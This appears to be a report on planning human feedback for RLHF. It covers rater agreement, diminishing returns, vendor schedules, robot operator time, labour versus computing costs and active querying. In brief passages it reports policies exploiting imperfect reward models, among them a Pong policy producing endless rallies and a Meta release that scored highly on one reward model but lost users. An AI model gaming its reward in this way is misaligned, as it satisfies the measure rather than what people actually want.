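Comparisons are less informative when the two outputs are close in quality. Raters for *Llama 2* recorded how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. When they called it significantly better, the helpfulness reward model predicted their choice 80.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% when the difference was negligible or the rater was unsure, compared with 50% for random guessing.

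People can also disagree about which of two outputs is better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives two examples from the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues. Raters split evenly on one pair, with 11 choosing each summary, and all chose the same summary in the other. The developers would have learned almost nothing about which summary was better from a single vote on the evenly split pair.

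Agreement between raters shows how much noise to expect. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group of raters, who supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Suppose two raters each choose the better output with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

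For agreement of 73%, this gives p = [1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)] / 2 ≈ 0.84, so each rater is right about 84% of the time.

If both outputs were equally likely to be better beforehand, an answer from a rater who is right with probability p carries

1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits

At 84% accuracy this comes to about 0.36 bits instead of one, so it takes 2.8 such answers to supply as much information as one error-free answer. The same calculation for other reported agreement rates gives:

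| Task | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per answer | Answers equal to one error-free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies, researchers and crowdworkers (Bai and colleagues) | 63% | 75% | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| Summaries, hardest comparisons (Stiennon and colleagues) | 65% | 77% | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| Instructions, training raters (Ouyang and colleagues) | 73% | 84% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Instructions, separate raters (Ouyang and colleagues) | 77% | 87% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
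| Summaries, easiest comparisons (Stiennon and colleagues) | 85% | 92% | 0.59 | 1.7 |

A rise in agreement from 63% to 77% therefore more than doubles the information in each answer. The first row is the least certain, because the researchers and crowdworkers may have wanted different things from a chatbot rather than made mistakes equally often.

The Atari experiments offer a check on this arithmetic. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports that people gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. At those rates, the formula predicts that 1.4 to 1.9 human answers are needed to match one error-free answer. Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback often did about as well as error-free simulated feedback that used 40% fewer labels, a ratio of 1.7 human labels to one simulated label. The match may be partly luck, since they also attribute the difference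 to inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling speed. Errors at those rates did little damage in most games but seriously harmed learning in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The same 73% agreement could also arise if 46% of pairs were so clear that everyone agreed and the rest were toss-ups on which raters agreed half the time. Asking more raters about each pair would then be useless, because the outputs in a toss-up are equally good. A result from Stiennon and colleagues suggests that real raters are closer to making independent mistakes. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to about 78% if everyone were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, and would not have risen at all if the disagreements came only from toss-ups.

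Even when a majority vote works, judging new pairs is usually more useful than judging the same pair again. If three raters are each right 84% of the time, their majority vote on one pair is right 93% of the time and gives about 0.64 bits of information. If they each judge a different pair, their answers give about 1.1 bits in total. Repeated judgements are more useful for checking raters and for test sets.

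Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected several ratings for each pair, kept the three most similar, and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. The remaining ratings had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raw answers a vendor delivers are likely to agree less.

### The range of prompts

A robot learning to hop needs feedback on only one task, while a chatbot needs it on almost anything a person might type. Even a large total can therefore leave few judgements for each kind of request. Wang, Zeng and colleagues include 8,063 pairs in languages other than English, but only 2.1% of them, about 170, are in Indonesian. About 100 of their 8,857 coding pairs are in Rust, a programming language.

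More answers to the same prompts are a poor substitute for new prompts. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on solutions to mathematics questions, with each solution labelled right or wrong. A training set of 11,000 questions with five solutions each has 55,000 examples, as does a set of 1,375 questions with 40 solutions each. At any given size, the sets with more questions gave better reward models. The advantage may not be as large for matters of taste, but their advice to look for varied prompts first fits the experience of other teams. Meta used simple comparisons of two answers for *Llama 2* because this let it collect a wider range of prompts.

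Rankings have a related weakness. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each answer appeared in several closely related comparisons. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, but 36 pairs from one prompt still provide evidence about only that prompt.

### A policy that keeps changing

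Training changes the outputs that the reward model has to score. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, a *Pong* policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless, repetitive rallies. The early comparisons had taught the reward model only part of the goal. More comparisons of the same early play would probably not have helped much, because the policy had not yet produced these rallies.

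For *Llama 2*, Meta collected comparisons every week and gathered new ones on the latest model's outputs before each round of training. Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week and collected their last 22,000 comparisons over roughly five weeks. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained with this fresh data. The raters may also have improved over that period, so the researchers ran another experiment that held the amount of data fixed to separate the effects.

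Comparisons also get harder as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. Good answers tend to be close in quality, and a dataset collected mostly from weaker models contains few of them. Late in a project, 10,000 new comparisons may therefore improve the reward model less than the first 10,000 did, even if the raters work just as carefully.

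The number of judgements needed also depends on how hard developers train the policy against the reward model. Bai and colleagues split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, after which the score from the model used in training increasingly exceeded the other's. Stiennon and colleagues pushed training further, until higher reward model scores went with summaries that people liked less. A team with few comparisons can reduce this risk by stopping policy training earlier, but the policy will improve less.

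### Diminishing returns

Reward models tend to improve by a similar amount each time the number of comparisons doubles. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on new pairs. The first doubling took 8,000 extra comparisons and the last took 32,000, so at $3.58 per comparison, the cost of the same gain would rise from about $29,000 to $115,000. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points, so a team that already has close to 64,000 comparisons might do better to spend its money on computing for a larger model.

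Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with accuracy rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Meta's reward models were still improving when the last of their 1.4 million comparisons were added. The last few hundred thousand may still not have been worth their price, because accuracy on a logarithmic curve can keep rising even when each extra point is extremely expensive.

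Other datasets show almost no gain from size. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that, for most of them, using more of the data did not improve performance on most tasks. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the same starting model on their full dataset and on its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. The full dataset has more than four times as many pairs, but the model trained on it scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, compared with 77.3% for the model trained on the older dataset.

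A reward model trained only on the multilingual pairs, a fifth of the new dataset, scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, higher than one trained on the whole dataset. The other pairs had taught the reward model to favour long answers, and in many RM-Bench cases the worse answer is longer. The ranking reversed when the researchers trained a chatbot. The reward model trained on general, scientific and coding pairs raised the chatbot's score on the Arena Hard benchmark from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. Long answers may have helped there too, but the result is still a reason not to choose data by reward-model accuracy alone.

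Policies also stop improving before their reward scores do. Hou and colleagues trained language models on more than 200,000 prompts, with a reward model scoring the answers. The reward rose throughout, but scores on tests of mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then barely moved. Larger policies gained less from the same reward model, with the gain falling from 4.4 points for a policy with nine billion parameters to 1.9 points for one with 200 billion. The experiment suggests that improvements in a reward model carry over only partly to the policy, but it does not directly measure the value of more comparisons, because the extra prompts needed no new human judgements.

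Training on more prompts can make a model worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raised the share of newly collected prompts used in training from 10% to 20% and then 50%, and performance fell noticeably. The paper attributes the drop to a scarcity of good training prompts, which meant that a larger selection included worse ones.

Asghari and colleagues argue that many papers obscure these patterns by plotting performance against the number of judgements on a linear axis, which squeezes the early gains into one corner of the graph. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling takes the same width, so a steady gain per doubling appears as a straight line. Their comparison shows that the curve also depends on the training method, since their online method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The figures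 above are therefore all results for particular datasets and methods.

### Using a pilot to set the count

A pilot can measure the slope for the actual task. One workable design uses 4,000 training comparisons on different prompts, plus 1,000 more as a test set. Two people judge each test pair, so the pilot needs 6,000 judgements. At three minutes each and $40 an hour, plus the vendor's margin from the earlier example, these cost about $18,000.

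1. Calculate how often the two raters of each test pair agree, and convert the result into accuracy and bits. If agreement is below about 65%, improve the instructions or choose less similar outputs before buying more.
2. Train reward models on random subsets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons. Train several at each size, because single runs vary.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on the same test pairs and plot it against the logarithm of the number of comparisons.
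4. Train policies with the reward models from the smallest and largest subsets. Have people compare both with the existing policy, to check that a more accurate reward model really gives a higher win rate.
5. Estimate what the next doubling would add, and compare its value with its cost.

The Atari results show why repeated runs matter. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* compares scores with 3,400 and 6,800 labels in six games. The score was higher with 6,800 labels in three games, the same in one and lower in two. It rose from 40 to 100 in *Breakout* but fell from 7,800 to 5,800 in *Q\*bert*, so testing either game alone would have given a misleading picture of what doubling the labels does.

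Reward-model accuracy suits most of the graph because every model can be tested on the same answers. A win rate needs new human judgements for each policy, so the pilot measures it only at the two ends. With 1,000 judgements, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If each doubling adds 1.5 points, the gain from a single doubling would be too small to detect, but the three doublings between 500 and 4,000 would add 4.5 points, which the test could just about detect.

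If the points lie close to a straight line, then

performance = a + b × log2(n)

where n is the number of comparisons, a is a constant and b is the gain from each doubling. Going from n to 2n means buying another n comparisons, so the next doubling pays while

b × value of one point > n × price per comparison

If each doubling of the number of comparisons adds 1.5 points of win rate, and each point is worth $30,000 to the project, a doubling is worth $45,000. At $3.58 per comparison, going from 8,000 to 16,000 costs about $29,000, so it is worth doing, but going from 16,000 to 32,000 costs about $57,000, which is more than the gain is worth. If a point were worth twice as much, the project should stop at 32,000 instead. The value of a point is often the least certain number in the calculation, so it deserves at least as much thought as the gain per doubling.

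The team should repeat the measurement after each round, since the policy's outputs will have changed and the gain per doubling may have shrunk. It should also draw separate lines for important kinds of prompt. General questions can dominate the overall line and make it look flat while performance in a language with 170 pairs is still improving quickly. The team can then spend the money for the next batch on that language alone.

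If accuracy stops rising as comparisons are added, the team should find out why before it stops buying them. When raters are right 84% of the time, even a reward model that always picked the better answer would match a single rater only 84% of the time, so that is the ceiling on measured accuracy. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4%, about the rate at which raters agreed with each other, so they still had room to improve. If a pilot levels off near 72%, a larger reward model or more varied prompts may raise accuracy further. If it levels off near 84%, the reward model has learned nearly everything it can from the raters about that kind of pair, and more comparisons of the same kind would mostly add cost.

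## Calendar time and computing

The order priced earlier, for 20,000 comparisons with a fifth of them repeated, needs 1,200 hours of judging. Thirty full-time raters could finish it in a week. But the buyer first has to find the raters and agree on instructions, and afterwards has to retrain the policy, test it and send its new outputs back for judging. These steps can add weeks that the 1,200 hours don't include.

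### The vendor's timetable

Lambert describes a market in which vendors can choose their customers. The good data companies are short of people they can organise well, so they favour well-known customers with large budgets, and a new team may have to wait. Buyers of comparisons in mathematics or coding have to reserve raters weeks ahead. If a team's model isn't ready in time, the team can't simply postpone, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months in advance. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

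The $500,000 contract in Lambert's example runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration. The buyer inspects the batches, finds where raters have interpreted the instructions differently than intended, and asks the vendor to correct this, so the buyer discards some of the early data. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. Because vendors deliver more in the later weeks, the buyer has spent less by the end of week four than the roughly $333,000, or two thirds of the contract, that six equal batches would imply.

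By the later weeks, a team doing this for the first time may have no improvement to show and still have to buy comparisons of outputs from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. A cheap precaution is to run the whole loop on a public dataset before the contract starts, because a fault in the training software costs much less to find when no raters are waiting.

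Example answers written by people are easier to schedule than comparisons, because developers need new comparisons as the policy changes. Developers use the example answers to train the starting model directly, so it doesn't matter what the current policy produces.

### How quickly comparisons go stale

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the outputs that raters judged. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that a reward model's high scores are already less reliable than its lower ones, and training pushes the policy toward high scores.

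Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta measured how fast this happens. Their paper, *CharacterFlywheel*, describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. At each of four dates in late 2024, they trained a reward model on all the comparisons available by then and tested it on every batch of comparisons. Some raters judged replies in finished conversations, while others chatted with the character and judged its replies as they went.

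| Latest batch in training | Days to next batch | Finished chats: accuracy on that batch, then on the next | Live chats: accuracy on that batch, then on the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 25 | 72.5%, 57.2% | 60.8%, 50.3% |
| 18 October | 31 | 72.1%, 55.7% | 64.4%, 51.0% |
| 18 November | 41 | 72.5%, 61.9% | 62.8%, 54.6% |

Within about a month, the reward models were little better than chance on live chats. The policy had changed in that time, but Meta had also been adding features such as image generation and adjusting the questions it put to raters, so comparisons might stay useful for longer in a project with a stable product.

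Old comparisons were still worth keeping. The reward model trained on everything up to December scored 74.2% on September's finished chats, slightly better than September's own model. The old data had simply not covered what came later. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* lists three choices for each new round: whether to train the reward model on the newest comparisons, all of them or a sample; whether to use the latest reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones; and whether to continue from the last policy, blend it with an earlier one or restart from the original. Meta added each new batch to the old ones and kept its instructions to raters largely consistent, which Nie and colleagues credit for the lack of conflict between batches.

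Fresh prompts also help. In one test, the researchers trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from users of the latest model and the other on prompts collected with earlier versions, and randomly assigned users to one or the other. Among people who used the product at all, those given the policy trained on fresh prompts used it 10.6% more. A team with live users can get this gain without buying new comparisons, because the reward model scores the replies. More use does not necessarily mean better conversation, so a project with a different goal would need its own test.

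Meta's twelfth version shows the danger of optimizing too far against one reward model. The reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, while a second one, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released the version, usage fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. Smaller updates are safer, but it takes more rounds to achieve the same improvement.

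### Choosing a schedule

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that RLHF in commercial systems is rarely a single pass. The choice is between collecting all the comparisons once, collecting them in periodic batches, and collecting them continuously while the policy trains. If raters and machines take turns,

calendar time = setup + rounds × (collection time per round + retraining and testing time per round)

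Hiring more raters shortens only the collection time. Suppose that retraining and testing take three working days, and that the 1,200 hours of judging are split equally between rounds. Leaving out setup, the schedules compare as follows:

| Schedule | Retrainings | Raters | Working days | Raters wait | Machines wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 1 | 30 | 8 | 0 days | 5 days |
| Five rounds, taking turns | 5 | 30 | 20 | 12 days | 5 days |
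| Five weekly rounds, overlapping | 5 | 6 | 28 | 0 days | 13 days |
| Continuous | Many small updates | 10 | 15 | 0 days if evenly paced | 0 days if evenly paced |

Doubling the raters to 60 would cut the one-off schedule by almost a third, from 8 days to 5.5. With five alternating rounds, it would save the same 2.5 days from a 20-day schedule.

In the overlapping schedule, raters judge one batch while the machines train on the previous one. Raters don't have to stop work between rounds, but each batch begins with outputs from a policy that is about to be replaced. This resembles the weekly schedule that Meta used for *Llama 2* and Bai and colleagues used at Anthropic. Meta updated its chat characters more slowly, releasing eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, or about one a month. Each release included a seven-day test on real users, which neither more raters nor faster processors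 would have shortened.

Continuous collection, which Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots, keeps the data freshest. The 15-day estimate in the table is based on the assumptions that the updates take as much total machine time as five separate retrainings and that ten raters answer as fast as the policy learns. But raters sleep and take breaks, so either the machines stop at night or the policy trains on older answers until morning. The team also has to keep the policy available to raters while it changes, which takes more engineering than sending a vendor a file once a week.

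Whether raters or processors should sit idle depends on which would cost less. Paying 30 raters $40 an hour to stand by for 12 days would cost $115,000, more than twice their $48,000 in wages for judging. A vendor would normally move them to other work, and the buyer might then get new people who need training. Eight rented processors at $2 an hour each cost only $384 a day, so a small project should leave the processors idle. A thousand processors cost $48,000 a day, as much as all the judging, so at that size it makes sense to keep extra raters ready.

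### Teaching a physical robot

More computing power can make a robot practise faster in simulation, but a physical arm takes the same time to pick up a marker however many processors the laboratory owns. Someone usually has to put the marker back, too. The reward may also require a person, as in the real-robot experiments of *SLOPE* (2026), where an operator watched and confirmed whether each attempt had succeeded.

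Most recent work on real robots uses demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task, and corrections, in which the person takes over when the robot goes wrong. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) taught an arm to insert a marker into a holder, thread a nut onto a peg and route a cable through clips. One cable session of 200 attempts took about 5.2 hours and produced 104 minutes of recorded motion. Each attempt therefore took 94 seconds on average, and the robot was moving for 31 of them. The rest of the time went on placing objects, resetting the scene and pauses.

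Multiplying recorded motion by three therefore gives a rough estimate of how long the operator was present. The researchers recorded which frames the person controlled, so the time spent steering can be calculated as well:

| Task | Recorded motion while collecting | Part steered by a person | Estimated operator presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert marker | 91 minutes | 42 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Thread nut | 74 minutes | 38 minutes | 3.7 hours |
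| Route cable | 244 minutes | 125 minutes | 12.2 hours |

The factor of three comes from a single cable session, so the estimates for the other two tasks are less certain. The estimates also leave out testing, which took another 367 recorded minutes for the marker across the three methods. That is about two hours of motion, or six hours of presence, for each method, which is longer than it took to teach the robot the task.

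Papers on earlier systems report shorter times for easier versions of such work. According to figures compiled by Ankile and colleagues, HiL-SERL learned to clip a cable in 1.25 hours and to fit an IKEA side panel in about two, and ConRFT learned to pick up a banana in 45 minutes. In these tasks, the starting position of the object or the arm varied by only a few centimetres, whereas Ankile and colleagues placed the marker and the nut anywhere in an area tens of centimetres across, at any angle. A third system, RL-100, took between 8 and 31.5 hours per task without any corrections during training. The papers count resets and pauses differently, so these times show whether training took closer to an hour or a day but can't be used to rank the methods.

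Many papers instead report how often a person took control. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), people controlled 15% to 20% of the robot's steps early in training and 0% to 3% near the end. *Res-HIL* (2026), which also reports fewer interventions than HiL-SERL, points out that this ratio is the share of interaction time under human control. It leaves out time spent watching, so an operator who steers for 3% of an hour but has to watch for the rest must still be paid for the full hour.

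In *UniIntervene* (2026), a model detects unproductive exploration and steers the robot back to a promising position. This cut human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. Again, labour costs would fall by a similar proportion only if the operator could leave or watch two robots at once. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) aims to remove the person from the training loop altogether, arguing that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long people can supervise a robot.

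Part of the operator's time may already be paid for. With a person stepping in when needed, the robots in *Mulligan* completed 98% of their attempts during data collection. If those attempts had been real work in a factory that already employed a supervisor, the extra cost of teaching would have been small. In a laboratory, where someone inserts the same marker hundreds of times only to teach the robot, the whole session is an extra cost.

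Computing that runs unattended can also replace some of the human work. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), collecting 200 real demonstrations to teach a robot to open a drawer took about two working days. The alternative achieved a higher success rate with 20 demonstrations, one working day to build a simulator, and about 11 hours of data generation and training that could run overnight. At the same pace, 20 demonstrations take a fifth of a day, so the first task needs 1.2 days of human work instead of two. Four tasks shared the simulator, which lowers the average to about 0.45 days per task. The training used two processors for 9.4 hours, which would cost less than $60 at $3 an hour per processor.

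In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a person spends about a minute filming the task and scanning the scene, and a computer turns the recording into 2,000 artificial demonstrations in two and a half hours. Steering the robot by hand takes about 48 seconds per demonstration, so two hours of a person's time yields 150. Assuming an eight-hour working day, the drawer demonstrations took nearly five minutes each, six times as long. An estimate borrowed from another laboratory could easily be wrong by a factor of six, and timing ten demonstrations on the actual robot would take less than an hour.

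### Labour against computing

For early chatbots, RLHF needed little computing compared with training the underlying language model. Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of work at a million billion operations per second. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the stage that imitates human-written answers and 60 for the reinforcement learning. Together, these stages added less than 2% to the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3, the model it started from.

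We can convert the 60 units into today's money using the method in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which divides the number of operations by what a processor achieves in an hour and multiplies the result by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3. If the processors work at 10% of their peak speed, the reinforcement learning would cost between $22,000 and $44,000. The 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT's reward model would cost between $131,000 and $296,000 at $40 an hour, assuming a minute per answer and the vendor's margin from the earlier example. But reinforcement learning can use processors very inefficiently. At 1% of peak speed, the lowest figure Denain and Wu consider, the computing would cost ten times as much and might exceed the cost of the labour.

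In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang attempt the same comparison for the whole industry. They compare the total estimated 2024 revenue of large data companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the total computing cost of the final training runs of six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The revenue was 3.1 times the computing cost.

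The two totals don't cover the same things. Vendor revenue includes a year of work for every customer, including data for experiments, tests and unreleased models, while the computing total covers only six successful runs. Revenue also excludes the labelling that AI companies do with their own staff, which is an error in the other direction. The claim that labelling costs grew 88-fold in a year is weaker still. Zhu and Kang attribute it largely to Mercor, whose revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million a year. That increase could not have multiplied a total containing Scale AI's $870 million by 88, so the figure is probably an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

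Counting only final training runs affects the comparison between labelling and computing costs the most. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3%, over slightly later periods, for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts before going public. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If labelling cost 3.1 times as much as the final runs, it would exceed all research computing only if final runs made up at least 32% of that computing. With the three companies' shares, the same ratio would put labelling at between 30% and 70% of research computing costs. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, nearly six times Scale AI's revenue from all its customers.

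Newer figures are consistent with this. In the post *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue puts spending on data from all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, but gives no source and leaves out AI companies' internal work. OpenAI alone plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder, and about $50 billion on all computing, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. The whole vendor market would equal about 22% of OpenAI's training budget. If final runs still took 9.6% of that budget, they would cost about $3.1 billion, and the vendor market would be 2.3 times as large. Including other companies' final runs would lower the ratio further.

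*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write all the text used to train 64 language models. Developers took most of that text from the web for free. Even at $3.85 an hour, the writing would cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as the training. This does not confirm the 3.1 ratio, because developers planning a round of feedback do not have to pay for that writing.

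Zhu and Kang also estimate labour costs for two smaller projects, assuming that each human-made example costs $100. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 examples. Human-made examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. Zhu and Kang note that labour would still cost more than computing in both projects at a tenth of the assumed price.

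A more useful number for a planner is the price at which the two costs are equal:

break-even price = cost of computing / number of examples

The break-even price of feedback, at which labour and computing would have cost the same, is $3.57 for MiniMax-M1. That is almost exactly the $3.58 that a comparison cost in the earlier example with $40-an-hour raters. For SkyRL-SQL it is 60 cents, and hardly any human judgement is that cheap. Experiments raise the break-even price. If the final run had used only a tenth of the project's computing, SkyRL-SQL's would have been $6. Human-made examples at $100 each would still have cost far more than the computing, but quick comparisons at $3.58 would have cost less. The many training runs of a reward search can raise the break-even price much further.

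## Getting the same reward from fewer questions

When judgements cost more than computing, a team can use more computing to reduce the number of judgements it needs. Many comparisons waste a rater's time because the reward model could have predicted the answer. In active querying, the policy produces more outputs than raters will see, and a program picks the pairs whose comparison should be most informative. A team can also ask fewer questions by building on earlier tasks or demonstrations.

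### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested active querying on a language model with nine billion parameters. The simulated rater that answered every question was a reward model trained on real human feedback. The prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other common uses, and the system worked through them in batches of 64:

1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
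2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, predicts which response the rater would choose in each pair.
3. The program measures how much the 100 predictions vary and sends the rater the pair with the most variation.
4. Once all 64 answers are in, the reward model and the small networks each take a training step to fit them.
5. The policy takes a training step towards responses that the updated reward model prefers. The next batch uses responses from this new policy.

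The small networks start with different random weights, so their predictions tend to be similar where past answers provide enough evidence and to differ elsewhere. Suppose half of them give response A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, and the rater's answer will be evidence against one half or the other. If all 100 networks predicted a toss-up, the average would still be 50%, but the predictions would not vary, so the program would not ask the rater about that pair.

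One prompt in the paper asks whether a remark about getting water from vegetables expresses a positive or a negative sentiment. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which differ only in wording. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", because choosing between them shows which sentiment the rater thinks is right.

### Preventing a collapse

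Updating the policy after every batch has a known drawback. Performance rises for a while and then collapses. Asghari and colleagues prevent this by adding a small positive constant, ε, to the signal that trains the policy:

signal for response A = P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε

A positive signal makes the policy more likely to write A again, and a negative one makes it less likely. The system uses each pair in both orders, so B gets a signal too. If the reward model gives A a 73% chance of winning, the signals before adding the constant ε are +0.23 for A and −0.23 for B. With ε at 0.05, they become +0.28 and −0.18.

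The evidence for the constant is experimental. A plausible explanation is that making a bad response less likely doesn't determine what the policy will write instead, and many strong downward pushes can therefore shift it towards text that nobody has judged. The constant weakens those pushes and slightly reinforces what the policy already writes. Lowering the learning rate and going back to a version saved before the collapse both gave lower win rates than the constant did.

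### The tenfold gain and the thousandfold projection

The new method matched ordinary RLHF with fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000. At the earlier labour budget's price of $3.58 per comparison, that would save about $644,000.

Part of that gain comes from updating frequently rather than from choosing better questions. Ordinary RLHF in this experiment collected all its comparisons on outputs of the starting policy. A version that updated after every 64 answers but showed the rater two of the sixteen responses at random also did much better than ordinary RLHF. A team that already retrains every week should therefore expect less than a tenfold saving from active querying.

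The paper also projects a gain of 1,000-fold at a million comparisons. This comes from fitting a curve to each method's results:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and each doubling of n divides the loss rate by 2^b. b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for ordinary RLHF if the gain is to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000-fold at a million.

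A million well-chosen comparisons are projected to match a billion ordinary ones. A billion is 5,000 times more than ordinary RLHF received in the experiment, and the formula assumes that both methods keep approaching a 100% win rate. The diminishing returns that Hou and colleagues found make that assumption doubtful. If ordinary RLHF levels off first, no number of comparisons would let it match the new method, and the ratio would be meaningless. If the new method levels off first, the gain will be smaller than projected. A billion comparisons would also cost about $3.6 billion, which no real project would spend, so the projected saving is unrealistic.

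### The extra computing and waiting

The new method uses much more computing than ordinary RLHF for each answer from the rater. The policy writes 32 responses per answer, sixteen to the prompt the rater is asked about and sixteen to a second prompt that it practises on without a label. Ordinary RLHF in the same experiment wrote four, two for the rater and two more during training.

With a tenth as many comparisons, the new method generates about 640,000 responses in total, close to the 800,000 for ordinary RLHF. But if it only halved the comparisons with real raters, it would generate four times as many responses as ordinary RLHF. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the model's parameters.

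Calendar time may be a bigger obstacle. Collecting 20,000 answers 64 at a time takes 313 batches, and each batch has to wait for the one before. With 64 raters online at once and three minutes per comparison, the judging alone takes about 16 hours. The raters also have to wait while the models update, and one slow rater holds up the other 63. A vendor that returned one batch a day would need 313 days. The method is therefore better suited to a team that has raters on call, or users who choose between responses as they work, than to a team that buys comparisons by the week.

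### When selection helps in theory

Ji, He and Gu analyse a simpler rule in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024). The program estimates how uncertain it is about the next answer and asks the rater only if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of questions grows no faster than

d² / Δ²

As in the earlier bound for linear rewards, d is the number of features that the reward depends on. Δ is the smallest gap in reward, across all prompts, between the best response and the next best. Halving this gap can quadruple the number of questions, because it takes more answers to tell close options apart.

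The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, so once the program has learned how much each feature matters, it can handle a million more prompts with hardly any new questions. A team that labels every prompt would have to pay for a million more labels. The guarantee is nearly useless when Δ is tiny, as it is for chatbots, because many prompts have two answers of almost equal quality. In experiments with language models, a practical version of the rule matched ordinary training with about half the comparisons. On an order of 20,000 comparisons, that would save about $36,000.

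An algorithm can also be uncertain about the right things and still collect useless comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three possible responses, one good and two equally bad. The algorithm they examine is uncertain how the bad responses compare with the good one, so it explores them by making the policy produce them more often. But it draws both responses in each pair from that policy, so raters keep comparing the bad responses with each other and rarely see the good one.

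Li and Yan prove that the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying far from the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially. The exponent is the largest possible reward divided by the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If that ratio is 10, the policy can be stuck for about 11,000 rounds. Comparing each new response with one from a fixed, poor policy doesn't solve the problem, because the new response nearly always wins and the comparison provides little information. Li and Yan propose comparing responses from the current policy with responses from the previous version.

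### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from a different selection rule. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and collected fresh comparisons as the policy changed. The rule picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. Other AI models supplied all the labels, and the policies had about two to seven billion parameters.

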